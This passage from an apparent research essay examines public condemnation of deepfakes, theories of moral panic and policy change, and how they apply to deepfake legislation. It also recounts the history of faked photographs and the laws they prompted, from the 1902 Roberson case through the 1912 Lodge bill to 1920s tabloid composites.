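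Öhman instead explains the case by pornography's role in the oppression of women. Kirkpatrick replies that such a video of a rich, heterosexual white man would also wrong him. Survey evidence gives this reply some support. Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, showed 1,925 adults in the US, the UK and Australia one AI-generated nude each and asked them to imagine that someone had made it from a real person's clothed photograph. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the harm of creating the image at 4.17 for female victims and 4.04 for male victims. They held the perpetrator about equally responsible in both cases.

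The harder objection is that a private deepfake resembles a sexual fantasy, which most people don't consider a wrong against anyone. Kirkpatrick answers that a fantasy stays in the mind, whereas making a deepfake involves extracting and using data about a real person's face and body. Someone who sees nothing wrong with the private video is unlikely to think this difference matters morally. Kirkpatrick concedes that appeals to intuition can't settle the disagreement and offers the account to those who already think the act is wrong.

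Brigham and colleagues told survey respondents to assume that they didn't know the video existed, as in Öhman's case, and at least 82 percent still objected to each sexual video. One wrote, "my body and how it looks belongs to me", which is close to Kirkpatrick's view. But the survey didn't rule out a leak, and another respondent thought a partner's video was fine as long as nobody shared it. Some of the 82 percent may have been objecting to the risk of a leak.

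Eaton and colleagues told participants to imagine that someone had shared an image of a woman on social media. Participants rated creating the image almost as harmful as sharing it (4.17 against 4.22), but their ratings of creation can't show what they would think of an image that stayed private.

Responses to the sporting videos are a problem for Kirkpatrick's view, at least as an account of what the public condemns. A partner who makes one without asking also takes away the subject's authority over their own likeness, yet only a third of respondents objected. Kirkpatrick claims only that this loss of authority is part of what makes deepfakes wrong, which could still be true if the wrong is usually minor. But a forecaster shouldn't expect unauthorised copying to provoke much backlash when the content is innocent and nobody loses work or money.

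### Experiments that vary realism

A direct test of the threshold claim would show people the same fake of a real person at several levels of realism and ask how wrong it was to make it. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find, and none of the studies of blame by Kugler and Pace, Brigham, Umbach or Eaton varies realism in this way. Some of them describe the fakes to respondents as highly realistic. Umbach and colleagues, for instance, told respondents that deepfake pornography looks very realistic and can be hard to recognise as fake.

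The most relevant experiments tested pictures of disasters. Bünzli and Eppler (2026), in *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, randomly assigned 534 people to read a call for climate action alone, with a schematic AI image of a flooded city, or with a nearly photographic one. The realistic image made people feel more pressured by the message (by 0.83 points, compared with an insignificant 0.07 for the schematic image). Feeling pressured was associated with anger and a readiness to argue back. In a second study of 552 people, both kinds of image made people feel more pressured, but the realistic ones had a larger effect (0.62 against 0.42).

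Realism can therefore increase resentment even when the image shows no identifiable person. It also made people more afraid and sad, as campaigners intend, which roughly offset the resentment. A third study, of 1,494 people, used only realistic images and examined where viewers thought they came from. Resistance was especially strong among those who suspected that AI had made the image or saw a label saying so. The study didn't assign suspicion at random, so those who suspected AI may have been more hostile to the message from the start. But the result suggests a complication for the threshold claim, because a fake that nobody suspects can't provoke resentment at being fooled until somebody exposes it.

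Other studies help explain how realism could lead to condemnation. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, found that distortions and deepfake artefacts can make a video less credible. Ringdahl's student thesis, *Deepfakes and the Erosion of U.S. Democracy* (2025), found a modest association among 104 participants between how realistic they thought a deepfake was and how far their trust fell. These findings concern belief and trust rather than blame, but a fake that more people believe can do more damage, and people may condemn it for that.

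Kugler and Pace provide another clue, since people saw more harm in a defamatory deepfake than in a defamatory written story. But this compares something that closely resembles a recording with something that doesn't, so it can't show whether blame keeps rising as a deepfake becomes more realistic or jumps once there is a recognisable picture and then levels off.

For sexual images, Eaton and colleagues' data suggest that the effect of realism on perceived harm levels off early. In a pretest, a separate group rated the realism of the six nudes at between 2.99 and 3.72 out of 5. The images were far from flawless, but their harm ratings still averaged above 4. American participants rated creating the image of a Black woman as less harmful (3.78) than creating those of an East Asian woman (4.05) or a white woman (4.11), although the pretest group had found it the most realistic of all. Eaton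 and colleagues attribute the difference to racism, and any effect of realism was too weak to offset it. Each participant in the main study also rated both realism and harm, but the researchers used realism only as a control. A reanalysis could show whether the two ratings are correlated, but not whether realism affects judgments of harm.

Victims report that realism matters. According to *There is nothing fake about the harm*, their distress often came from having to prove that an image was artificial. A more convincing image should make that harder. One perpetrator in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* said that the harmful cases were those where someone maliciously made the image seem real and shared it. He had an obvious reason to define harm that narrowly, and the perpetrators interviewed commonly played down the harm they had done.

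### Where realism should increase condemnation

Realism should matter most for fakes that do damage only if people believe them, such as invented confessions, false evidence and calls in a relative's cloned voice. The studies of blame all used images or video, so applying this to voices is an extrapolation. People can often shrug off a crude fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recount that when a poor deepfake of Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender appeared in March 2022, he dismissed it as a "childish provocation". A better one could have done serious damage and caused much more anger. But people get angry only once someone exposes the fake, so anger should track publicised cases of successful deception more closely than d', the measure of how well people distinguish fakes from real recordings. A clear label should remove much of the blame.

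Sexual fakes of real people will probably provoke strong condemnation as soon as viewers can recognise the person, well before the fakes become indistinguishable from photographs. More realism may harm the person further by making the image harder to prove fake. But people already rate the harm so highly that blame can't rise much, and labelling the image as synthetic probably won't reduce blame much either.

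For open parody and other harmless uses, realism should make little difference as long as the audience knows the clip is synthetic. But a convincing clip can lose its label when someone reposts it, and then it can deceive and harm people like any other fake.

Objections about lost work will probably depend on whether clients accept a synthetic version in place of a person's work. Realism matters for audiobook narration, but a synthetic illustration can replace an artist's work without looking like a photograph. The first complaints will probably come from the people who stand to lose work, perhaps long before audiences notice a change.

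An experiment could test the main prediction by showing people sexual fakes and false confessions at the same three levels of realism. If the prediction is right, blame should rise steeply with realism for the confessions and only slightly for the sexual fakes. If blame rose just as steeply for both, the threshold claim would have much better support than it does now.

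## How alarm about a medium spreads, fades and becomes law

People readily condemn sexual deepfakes when a researcher asks about them, even if they had barely heard of the practice before. For such opinions to change the law, many people have to voice alarm at about the same time, and a legislature has to act before they lose interest. Sociologists have mostly studied how alarm spreads and fades, while political scientists have studied how it leads to legislation.

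### Moral panic

The classic account of public alarm is *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) by the sociologist Stanley Cohen, who studied the British reaction to seaside fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. Cohen judged the reaction far larger than the fights warranted and called it a moral panic. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, divides Cohen's sequence into six steps:

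1. A condition, an event or a group comes to seem a threat to society's values.
2. The mass media present it in a stereotyped way.
3. Editors, bishops and politicians take a moral stand.
4. Recognised experts offer diagnoses and remedies.
5. The authorities devise new ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones.
6. The threat disappears, or it gets worse and becomes more visible.

Cohen accepted that a panic could stall or change course. He thought the press played the largest part in it, through ordinary news habits rather than a conspiracy. Reporters exaggerated the fights, predicted worse to come and turned the groups' names into symbols of menace. Journalists covering deepfakes also make predictions, and *Conjecturing fearful futures* (Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson, 2021) treats their accounts of the technology as fearful conjecture.

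Two other sociologists, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, turned the idea into a checklist in 1994. An episode counts as a moral panic if it meets five criteria:

- Concern: people worry more than before about what some group is doing, and the worry appears in polls, news coverage and lobbying.
- Hostility: they treat the group as an enemy of respectable society, or what Cohen called a folk devil.
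- Consensus: a substantial part of society agrees that the threat is real, serious and the group's fault.
- Disproportion: the worry exceeds what the actual harm would justify.
- Volatility: the alarm erupts suddenly and soon subsides.

Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks this list omits an essential part of Cohen's idea, which is that people in a moral panic also search their consciences and see the offending conduct as a symptom of some wider decline. Commentators alarmed by political deepfakes often see a fake speech this way, as a sign that the public can no longer agree on facts. *Moral panics in social media times* (2025) similarly traces fear of disinformation to anxiety about what other people say and read online.

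Goode and Ben-Yehuda gave campaigners a larger role in panics than Cohen did, and the press a smaller one. They considered whether panics start with ordinary people's anxieties, with elites who want a distraction, or with interest groups in the middle ranks of society, and concluded that the most effective panics combine popular feeling with interest-group agitation. So panic and organised interests can both help explain the same deepfake law.

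Critcher's American example shows how quickly a panic can produce law. In 1981 a stranger abducted and murdered Adam Walsh, a child in Florida, and his parents became prominent activists. A national campaign claimed that 1.5 million children went missing every year. In 1982 a federal law created a national system for recording missing persons, and in 1984 another created a national centre for missing and exploited children. Attention declined from 1985 as journalists attacked the inflated claims, but the centre remained.

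According to Critcher, a panic may decline because a newer problem displaces the old one, because opponents discredit the people who raised the alarm, or because controls reduce the problem itself. Critcher adds that a law can end a panic by seeming to resolve the problem, even if the law is largely symbolic. A fall in worry about nudification tools in 2027 would therefore not show that the worry had been groundless, since the EU ban may have reassured people.

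### Two cycles of technology panic

Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, asks why people have had almost the same argument about radio, comic books, television, video games and social media. Orben, a psychologist, describes a cycle with four stages:

1. Panic creation. People assume that technology changes society and that society can do little to steer it. In one study that Orben cites, 53 percent of policymakers agreed that technology is an unstoppable, autonomous force. As more people adopt a new medium, critics connect it with something that already worries them, such as teenage crime or depression.
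2. Political outsourcing. Politicians win attention by defending children against an industry, but they leave the search for solutions to scientists, whose research they fund or commission.
3. Wheel reinvention. Researchers have no theory to carry over from the last medium. They begin again with the crude question of whether the new one harms everyone who uses it, and only later ask which people and which content.
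4. No progress, then a new panic. The evidence comes too slowly to guide policy. A newer technology attracts the worry, and politicians feel less pressure to regulate the old one, although nobody has settled whether it was harmful.

The third stage fits research on the realism of synthetic media fairly well. Each detection experiment uses its own generators, clips and viewers, so nobody can combine the results into a single trend.

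In Orben's account, panics begin when a technology becomes popular, regardless of how realistic its output is. Radio, for example, could be popular and alarming without deceiving anybody. With image generators, popularity and realism rose together, so their effects are hard to separate.

Orben mostly discusses fears about what a medium does to the young people who use it, which limits how far the cycle applies to deepfakes. Parents can get used to a radio in the house, but when a student makes a fake nude of a classmate, the image harms the classmate rather than the user, however familiar the software has become. Pressure to regulate sexual deepfakes may therefore outlast the novelty of the tools.

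The Center for Data Innovation, an advocacy group that opposes early regulation of AI, has published its own "tech panic cycle". *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) divides the cycle into Trusting Beginnings, Rising Panic, Deflating Fears and Moving On. In this account, only specialists know the tool at first, and alarmists, who can't yet point to actual misuse, warn of imaginary harms. Threatened industries, journalists and politicians then amplify the warnings. As people start using the tool, they find that the fears were exaggerated, and the alarmists turn to something newer.

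Grady and Castro's examples of imaginary harms include a claim by the campaign group Access Now that Microsoft had trained its voice generator, Vall-E, by secretly listening to meetings on its Teams software. They reply that Microsoft had used Libri-Light, a public archive of recordings. The false claim is a fair example of panic, but correcting it doesn't show that voice cloning is harmless.

Grady and Castro argue that a panic ends because people learn that the danger was small, whereas Orben, who describes a similar cycle, argues that people move on to another technology without learning whether there was a danger. Grady and Castro therefore want governments to hold off on laws aimed at generative AI until the hysteria passes. Orben warns that a government that waits for good evidence may find the technology too entrenched to control, and suggests acting earlier and correcting the policy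 as evidence arrives.

Grady and Castro support their cycle with printed books, recorded sound and film, all of which became ordinary parts of life. A list of technologies that people eventually accepted can't show how often alarm is justified. A fair test would have to cover every technology that caused alarm, including those that turned out to be dangerous.

The cycle also doesn't specify how long each stage lasts, so a forecaster can't use it to predict when lawmaking will slow down. In May 2023 Grady and Castro wrote that the panic over generative AI was entering its most volatile stage. American states have passed the great majority of their deepfake laws since then, and were still passing them three years later. A defender of the cycle can say that the panic has simply lasted longer than usual, or that many of these laws regulate harmful uses and not generative AI itself.

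### The dispute over proportion

To call alarm disproportionate, one has to know how much harm there is. Slačálek, in *Morální panika a její kritici*, concludes that nobody can judge scientifically how much alarm is proportionate. Garland describes a similar objection from the writer Simon Watney, that a sociologist who finds an overreaction has only compared the public's picture of a problem with his own. Harm is especially hard to measure when people fear something that hasn't happened yet, or object to a moral wrong as well as a material loss.

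Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, answers two such critics, Benjamin Cornwell and Annulla Linders, using the American alarm over LSD in the 1960s. They held that concern and harm are too different to compare, but also that the public's reaction to LSD was in proportion to the threat. Goode points out that these claims contradict each other, since calling a reaction proportionate requires comparing concern with harm. This is a good reply to anyone who makes both claims, but it doesn't answer a critic who makes only the first.

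Goode's comparison with alcohol is more useful. In the 1960s alcohol could also cause delusions and harm unborn children, yet it provoked far less outrage than LSD. This argument only requires showing that a comparable or greater harm caused much less alarm, so it doesn't need an absolute scale of harm.

Goode also lists signs that alarm is exaggerated. Journalists repeat horror stories without checking them, people describe the worst outcomes as typical, and politicians propose laws that suspend ordinary constitutional guarantees. In 1967 the journal *Science* published a weak study claiming that LSD damaged chromosomes, and the claim spread across the country. A detailed refutation four years later received much less attention. These signs are evidence of bad arguments, but they don't show that the danger is small, since people can spread false stories about serious dangers too.

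*Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic* proposes that researchers study actual conditions alongside the claims people make about them. Garland takes a similar view of factual questions, such as how often something happens or how much damage it does. He accepts that reasonable people will disagree about whether an act is evil, and that data won't settle the disagreement.

Facts can change a sceptic's mind about whether a fear is a moral panic, as they did for the historian Philip Jenkins. Jenkins had written several books on moral panics and set out to write another, debunking the fear of child pornography on the internet. As Garland recounts, he found a great deal of it, much of it worse than he had imagined, and ended up trying to raise public concern. If the analyst's own attitude decided the result, a sceptic like Jenkins shouldn't have found a real problem.

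Scholars' attitudes still affect which reactions they are willing to call panics. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several specialists declined to use the term for the public response, though they noted that the response fitted the model in most respects. Garland suspects they thought the term would offend the victims. The same reluctance may affect writing about deepfakes. It is easier to call fear of fake political speeches a panic than to call fear of fake nudes of schoolchildren one, and evidence may explain only part of that difference.

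Whether alarm is proportionate to harm matters to forecasters mainly because it helps them predict how long the alarm will last. Alarm that responds to continuing harm should persist as long as new victims appear, while alarm that depends mostly on novelty should fade or move to another subject even though the practice continues.

### Do deepfakes fit?

Wilde accepts that machine learning has made deepfakes easier to produce and harder to tell from genuine recordings, but is more sceptical about the expected consequences and about technical remedies. The "backstop" in the paper's title recalls the philosopher Regina Rini's argument that recordings keep people honest because a recording could expose anyone who misdescribes a public event. If recordings lose that role, Wilde would strengthen the institutions that establish what is true instead of relying on digital tools to certify each file.

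Alarm about deepfakes seems to meet some of the five criteria for a panic but not others, and the result depends on what the deepfakes are used for.

Concern is evident in the hundreds of bills legislators have introduced and in surveys, where large majorities condemn sexual deepfakes. There is also a fair amount of consensus. The European Parliament backed a ban on nudification tools by a margin rarely seen on contested subjects. Consensus on political deepfakes is weaker because rules against them also restrict satire and political speech.

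People who make sexual fakes of classmates, or sell apps for making them, are obvious targets for hostility. It is less clear whom to blame for political fakes, which might come from a foreign government, a rival campaign or a joker. Goode finds it hard to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil, so fear of political deepfakes may be closer to a general worry about risk than to the moral panic Cohen described.

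Goode's comparison with alcohol suggests a similar test for disproportion. If novelty drove the condemnation of sexual deepfakes, people should treat them as worse than older abuses that do similar harm. In the ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues, respondents wanted slightly more punishment for sharing a real intimate image than for sharing a deepfake. This counts against panic, at least among the general public, though legislators could still be giving the new offence more attention than the old one.

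The case that alarm was disproportionate is stronger for political deepfakes, where much of the early alarm was prediction. Sherman and colleagues discussed with Wilde what did and did not happen with deepfakes in the 2024 elections. A federal judge also struck down a California law on political deepfakes in 2025, which fits one of Goode's warning signs. But one unconstitutional statute may only show that the drafters went too far in responding to a real risk.

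Volatility is the criterion that fits worst, because alarm about deepfakes was well under way by 2019 and legislators were still acting on it in late 2026. A defender of the panic explanation could describe this as several short panics, over the Pelosi video, the new image generators and then Grok. Garland allows for panics that build on one another, as drug scares have done. But almost any lasting concern can be divided into short bursts in hindsight, so this reading needs evidence that alarm subsided between them.

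Other writers think governments have reacted too little. Ntow (2025), in *The Deepfake Blindspot in AI Governance*, argues that harms are mounting while rules remain fragmented and poorly matched to the threats. Ntow opens with a viral TikTok video that seems to show a US-certified doctor giving medical advice the doctor never gave. One video can't establish how large the problem is, but underreaction is possible too. Garland, following Cohen's later work, treats denial as the opposite of moral panic.

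John Wihbey, writing in Tech Policy Press in November 2025, agrees with Wilde that technical tools are insufficient, because a certificate of authenticity is useless to people who distrust whoever issued it. But Wihbey also thinks the institutions people would have to rely on, such as universities, are losing authority. This is more of a problem for Wilde's remedy than for the suspicion that alarm about deepfakes is a panic, since the alarm could be exaggerated even if the institutions that might calm it are weak.

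### From attention to legislation

Sociologists who study panics often treat a new law as the natural result of alarm, while political scientists have paid more attention to the many problems that alarm people but never lead to a law.

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". For some time, only specialists notice a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that a determined society can fix it. They gradually realise that a fix would be expensive or require sacrifices from people who benefit from current arrangements. Interest declines and moves to another subject, returning only occasionally, but any agencies or programmes created at the height of concern usually survive.

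Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if it harmed only a minority, if the arrangements that caused it benefited a majority or a powerful few, and if it could not hold the public's interest for long. Sexual deepfakes meet the first condition, and arguably the second, because the models behind nudification tools also have popular and profitable uses. They fit the third poorly because new victims, some of them famous, keep the subject in the news. Rules on watermarks and file records are much less able to hold attention once the initial fear has passed.

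The cycle implies that reformers should act early, before the public starts to consider what reform would require. American administrative history gives this some support, since government activity in a policy area, such as creating and reorganising agencies, has tended to peak with public concern or just after it. This pattern describes typical timing and does not show which concerns will lead to action.

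John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of health and transport policy in Washington, describes three largely separate streams in policymaking. In one, people come to see certain conditions as problems. In another, specialists draft and refine proposals, often long before anyone in power wants them. The third is politics, which includes elections, changes of government and the public mood. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to join the three. It may close within weeks or months.

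Policy windows can open on a schedule, as when a law comes up for renewal or a legislature begins its session, or without warning after a scandal. In both cases, the advocates who succeed usually have a proposal ready. The European ban on nudification tools, which followed the Grok outcry, and California's AB 730, which followed the Pelosi video, both fit this pattern well, because legislators added the new rules to measures already in progress.

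The weakness of Kingdon's account is that a window is easier to recognise once a law has passed. If nothing passes, one can always say the window wasn't open. A forecaster can avoid this by listing the observable parts of a window beforehand, such as whether a suitable bill exists, who sponsors it and when the session ends.

Thomas Birkland examined the scandals and disasters that open policy windows in *After Disaster* (1997). He calls an incident a potential focusing event if it is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, concentrates that harm on a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Many potential focusing events change nothing.

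Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes led to more sustained policy discussion than hurricanes did, partly because seismologists and engineers were organised and had proposals to make, while few comparable advocates were pressing for action on hurricanes. Damage alone therefore doesn't explain the reaction. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 had a clearer effect. Congress had argued for years over oil-spill liability, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

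The Grok affair of January 2026 has most of the features of a focusing event that Birkland describes. The images appeared on a public platform, so victims, journalists and officials learned of them at the same time. Nudification apps had been available for years, but much of the harm happened in private and many victims had reason to keep quiet. Visibility explains the difference in public reaction better than realism does, because even a perfect fake can't become a focusing event if nobody exposes it, and a crude one can if it spreads widely enough.

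### How sexual psychopath laws spread

A scandal in one state can also lead to laws in others. The American criminologist Edwin Sutherland studied this process in *The Diffusion of Sexual Psychopath Laws* (1950). These laws let courts send people whom psychiatrists diagnosed as sexual psychopaths to mental hospitals, often indefinitely. Michigan passed the first in 1937, and more than half of the states had one by the mid-1980s.

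Sutherland found that sexual psychopath laws followed a recurring sequence. A few serious sex crimes, especially against children, received wide publicity and frightened a community. Residents and officials responded with agitated activity. The state then appointed a committee, which recommended a sexual psychopath law. Psychiatrists guided the committee and presented the law as the scientific way to protect the public. Sutherland thought psychiatrists were the most important interest group behind the laws. They gained professional standing from a system that treated offenders as patients.

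Law enforcement also contributed to the fear. In *Only Yesterday*, Lave quotes FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, who in 1947 called sex offences the fastest-growing type of crime and compared offenders to wild beasts. The laws eventually declined, but Lave describes later statutes on sexually violent predators as a second American wave of the same kind. A legal response can therefore return decades after it falls out of use.

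Later researchers gave citizens' groups and the police a larger role than Sutherland did, alongside the press and the psychiatrists. Sutherland also studied mainly states that passed laws, so it is difficult to tell how often the same fear produced no law. To estimate that, a researcher would need states with similar crimes and publicity but no statute.

Even so, the study helps test the threshold claim. The same image and voice software reached every American state at about the same time, so its realism can't explain why California, Texas and Virginia had deepfake laws in 2019 while others waited for years. The differences must come from something that varies between states, such as local scandals, legislative calendars, organised sponsors or the influence of neighbouring states. Realism could still help explain why lawmaking increased nationwide after 2022.

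If deepfake laws spread as Sutherland described, we would expect later states to copy wording from earlier ones, and some to legislate without a serious incident of their own. Researchers could test this by comparing the texts of bills and the dates of local cases. If states were instead reacting independently to media crossing a threshold of realism, their legislators would have less reason to copy one another's wording.

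### Why alarm often passes without a statute

Sometimes people want a medium regulated but no one has drafted a bill. Chris Umé, who made the Tom Cruise deepfakes, said in 2021 that he favoured legislation, and many experts were worried by then. But before legislators can vote, someone has to define the forbidden act, choose a penalty and decide how to treat parody and news reporting. If this work starts only after a scandal, public attention may fade before the bill is ready.

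A drafted bill also needs people who will keep pressing for it. Actors have a union that can write to legislators every year, while the victims of sexual deepfakes are scattered and may suffer further if they speak publicly. The women Sultana and colleagues interviewed expected their communities to blame the victim, and where that happens, condemnation falls on her and produces no demand for regulation. Parents' groups, women's organisations or a determined legislator can campaign in the victims' place. This shortage of advocates among victims may be why famous or unusually outspoken ones matter so much.

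Even a popular bill with a strong sponsor can fail if someone is in a position to block it, as Ted Cruz was when the deepfake bill reached the Senate floor. Opponents without that power are weaker. The advertising industry objected to California's labelling rule for AI-generated performers, but Newsom signed it. A forecaster should therefore ask what opponents can do, since the volume of their objections may be a poor guide.

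Regulators can also turn down an organised group with a clear grievance. Grady and Castro mention that the American musicians' union asked the Federal Radio Commission in 1930 to limit the playing of records on air. Records were plainly replacing live performance, but the union couldn't persuade the commission, which had the power to act.

More realistic fakes may make some of these obstacles easier to overcome. A more convincing voice clone can replace more actors and deceive more families, which gives more people a reason to organise. But realism leads to law in this way only if people notice their losses and someone represents them. The models compared below allow for this indirect effect, although none requires outputs to reach a particular level of realism.

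| Model | Main inputs | Expected timing | Role of realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral panic (Cohen; Goode and Ben-Yehuda) | A supposed threat to values, someone to blame, press coverage and campaigners | Alarm rises fast and soon fades; laws come during or shortly after it | None required; a convincing fake may make the threat more believable |
| Orben's cycle | A newly popular technology and an existing social worry | Pressure to regulate falls when a newer technology takes over | None; popularity starts the cycle |
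| Tech panic cycle (Grady and Castro) | Alarmist claims, threatened industries and news coverage | Fear peaks before most people know the tool well, then falls with use; no dates | None required; new capabilities can cause smaller panics |
| Issue-attention cycle (Downs) | A dramatic event and, later, awareness of the cost of a remedy | Action is likeliest near the peak of concern | Indirect, if it makes an event more dramatic |
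| Policy windows (Kingdon) | A recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics | Laws cluster around sessions, renewals, elections and scandals | Indirect, as one possible reason to see a problem |
| Focusing events (Birkland) | A sudden, visible harm and a group able to use it | Attention jumps after the event; law follows only in some cases | Indirect; exposure matters more |
| Diffusion of laws (Sutherland) | Publicised crimes, public fear, a committee and experts with a remedy | States act at different times, with later ones following earlier ones | None; it can't explain differences between states with the same tools |

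## Doctored photographs since 1900

Photographers could make convincing fakes long before computers. Mathew Brady assembled a picture of a meeting of Abraham Lincoln's cabinet that never took place, as Steinbauer recounts in *Faking It With Pictures* (2026). Freethink's *America tried to ban fake photos in 1912* quotes an 1897 passage in which the New-York Tribune called the belief that photographs do not lie an "exploded notion". Nobody tested whether viewers could detect these fakes, so the evidence for their realism is mostly that people paid for them or were fooled by them. If realism alone were enough to bring about a ban, American legislators should have banned faked photographs by about 1900. New York did pass an important law on photographs in 1903, but in response to a genuine picture.

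### A portrait on a flour advertisement

Abigail Roberson, a 17-year-old from Rochester, New York, had her portrait taken at a local studio for her own use. Months later she found it in an advertisement for flour, according to Gandhi (2026) in *A Teen Girl's Stolen Photo Sparked America's First Battle Over Image Rights*. The companies behind the advertisement had distributed about 25,000 copies with the slogan "Flour of the Family". Roberson sued them for $15,000 and a court order to make them stop.

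New York's highest court rejected her claim by four votes to three. Chief Judge Parker (1902), in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co*, noted that she did not allege libel and that the likeness was very good. She complained that people recognised her. Parker found no precedent for a legal right to privacy, an idea he traced to an 1890 article in the Harvard Law Review. He also thought a court that created such a right could not confine it to portraits, because the same principle would cover a written description of someone's looks or a spoken remark about their habits. But he said a legislature could forbid people to use someone's name or picture in advertising without consent, and that this would leave the rest of the law undisturbed.

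The ruling caused an outcry. *A Historical Retrospective on New York’s Right of Privacy Law* (2018) recounts that *The New York Times* wrote in August 1902 of "savage and horrible practices" and predicted that decent people would demand a law. The next year, the legislature made it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and let the person sue. This was close to the rule Parker had suggested, so a proposal was almost ready when the outcry began.

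Gandhi connects the public's anger with the Kodak camera, which went on sale in 1888 and let strangers photograph anyone in the street. This gives some support to the view that cheap access provokes regulation. Cheap cameras may explain why so many people sympathised with Roberson, but they had little to do with her case, because she had posed willingly in a studio and the injury came from what two companies did with the photograph.

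The episode also fits poorly with the idea that new laws need an organised sponsor. The historian Jessica Lake told Gandhi that Roberson had neither money nor good connections. But newspapers took up her cause, and they may have acted as the sponsor, as a union or trade association does for other bills.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Sperry and Hutchinson Company v. Rhodes* (1911). A company that had used a woman's portrait in advertising argued that the law took its property, since before 1903 the owner of a photograph could use it freely. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that the law covered only photographs taken after it came into force, so the company had never owned an unrestricted right to this one. The criminal provision is still in force, and the text in the New York State Senate's *Right of privacy* (2024) now also covers a person's likeness and voice.

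People later used the 1903 law against fakes, though it was not written for that purpose. In 1909 the film company Vitagraph used actors in a studio to re-enact a collision between two ships. The film used the name and picture of a man called Binns, who sued and won. The court objected that the scenes were "mainly the product of the imagination", although the *Historical Retrospective* doubts that a court would reason this way today. In 1938 Pauline Myers won a case against a newspaper publisher over a photograph meant for an artist's use, which someone had altered to emphasise her semi-nudity. Bunk, a history site, reports that she relied on New York's privacy laws but that the case counted as libel because of the alteration. Neither account suggests that the result depended on how convincing the picture was.

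The law also has important limits. According to the *Historical Retrospective*, people in New York still have no general right to sue someone for publishing embarrassing private facts about them or portraying them in a false light. A fake made out of spite, and not to sell anything, could fall outside the statute.

### Posing with the president

From the start of William Taft's presidency in 1909, visitors to Washington could pay about half a dollar for a faked photograph of themselves shaking his hand. The photographer kept stock plates of Taft with his arm extended and added the customer. Bridal couples were especially keen, according to *Faked Photographs* (1912), a report in New Zealand's *Dominion* newspaper that drew on the London *Daily Telegraph*'s Washington correspondent.

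In 1911 a federal prosecutor told the photographer to leave the president out of the souvenirs. The photographer appealed to the White House, which backed the prosecutor. Pessimists Archive's *The 1912 War on Fake Photos* points out that the souvenirs broke no law. The *Telegraph*'s correspondent thought they did, and told readers that the Supreme Court had recently made a person's photograph his or her own property. The correspondent probably meant the Rhodes ruling, which allowed New York to keep its statute but gave nobody in Washington a new right.

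The same report describes a fake photograph of Theodore Roosevelt talking to the driver of a coal wagon. Roosevelt didn't mind the pose or being shown with the driver, but he insisted that the meeting had never happened, and sales of the photograph stopped. So he objected only to the deception, and informal pressure was enough to satisfy him.

The demand for a law came in 1912, after police found a fugitive wanted for human trafficking carrying a doctored photograph of himself with President Taft. He had reportedly used it to win his victims' trust. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts had reportedly also come across a photograph of himself with someone he had never met. The Justice Department drafted a bill, and Lodge introduced it on 29 July.

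Since 1909, someone had begun using the pictures differently, but there is no sign that the technique had improved. The illusion had been good enough from the beginning to keep customers paying. Officials had moved against the souvenirs before the fugitive's arrest, so criminal use doesn't explain all of the disapproval, but it does seem to explain why a complaint about one shop became a national bill.

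Lodge's bill made it a crime "to make, sell, publish, or show" a "fraudulent or untrue photograph, or picture purporting to be a photograph" without the permission of the person shown. The penalty was up to six months in jail or a fine of up to $1,000. A Pennsylvania newspaper, the *Intelligencer Journal*, welcomed the bill as a remedy for "photographic crimes". The magazine *American Photography* called it "indefensible" and warned that photographers and publishers would face endless blackmailing lawsuits.

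The bill's wording was broad. PetaPixel's *113 Years Ago, the US Tried to Outlaw Fake Photographs* describes comic fakes of the presidential candidates that the New-York Tribune printed on 8 September, with Taft on an elephant, Woodrow Wilson on a donkey and Roosevelt on a moose. Read literally, the bill would have made each of these a crime unless the candidate had agreed to it. A studio that narrowed a sitter's waist without asking might also have risked prosecution.

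The Senate apparently never voted on the bill, which died when that Congress ended in March 1913. That same month, a newspaper reported that fake photographs with Wilson were on sale.

Pessimists Archive, a project that collects past scares about technology, attributes the bill's failure to its breadth and its focus on speculative harms. The project notes that nobody defending the bill mentioned fake nudes, although police in Chicago had arrested a gang for selling fake nudes of society women in 1891, and another gang was using indecent trick photographs for blackmail in 1905. The point about breadth is plausible, since that was photographers' main complaint. Calling the harms speculative seems less fair, because the fugitive's victims were real people. The bill never came to a vote, so there is no tally of senators' views. Lodge also introduced it late in a session, in an election year,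 and most bills fail whatever their merits.

A few years later, in 1916, the U.S. Congress passed a narrower law against false advertising in the District of Columbia. It applied to advertising in any form, including pictures and film, if the advertiser meant to sell something or attract investment. It did not cover false pictures made for other purposes.

### Composites in the news

In the 1920s the *New York Graphic*, an evening tabloid, began publishing composites as news illustrations. Its staff posed models in scenes that had never been photographed, then pasted the heads of the real participants onto the models' bodies. Steinbauer writes that Harry Grogin, the assistant art director, sometimes merged as many as twenty photographs into one. Subjects ranged from executions to bedroom scandals. In August 1926, a picture of the film star Rudolph Valentino entering Heaven brought in 100,000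 extra readers.

Nobody could have mistaken that picture for a record of events, but a bedroom scene with real people's faces could mislead. The editors captioned each picture a "composograph" and argued that the label kept them honest. Readers evidently didn't mind, since circulation eventually reached 350,000, but advertisers were more wary. The paper gave up composites in a late attempt to become respectable, and went bankrupt in 1932.

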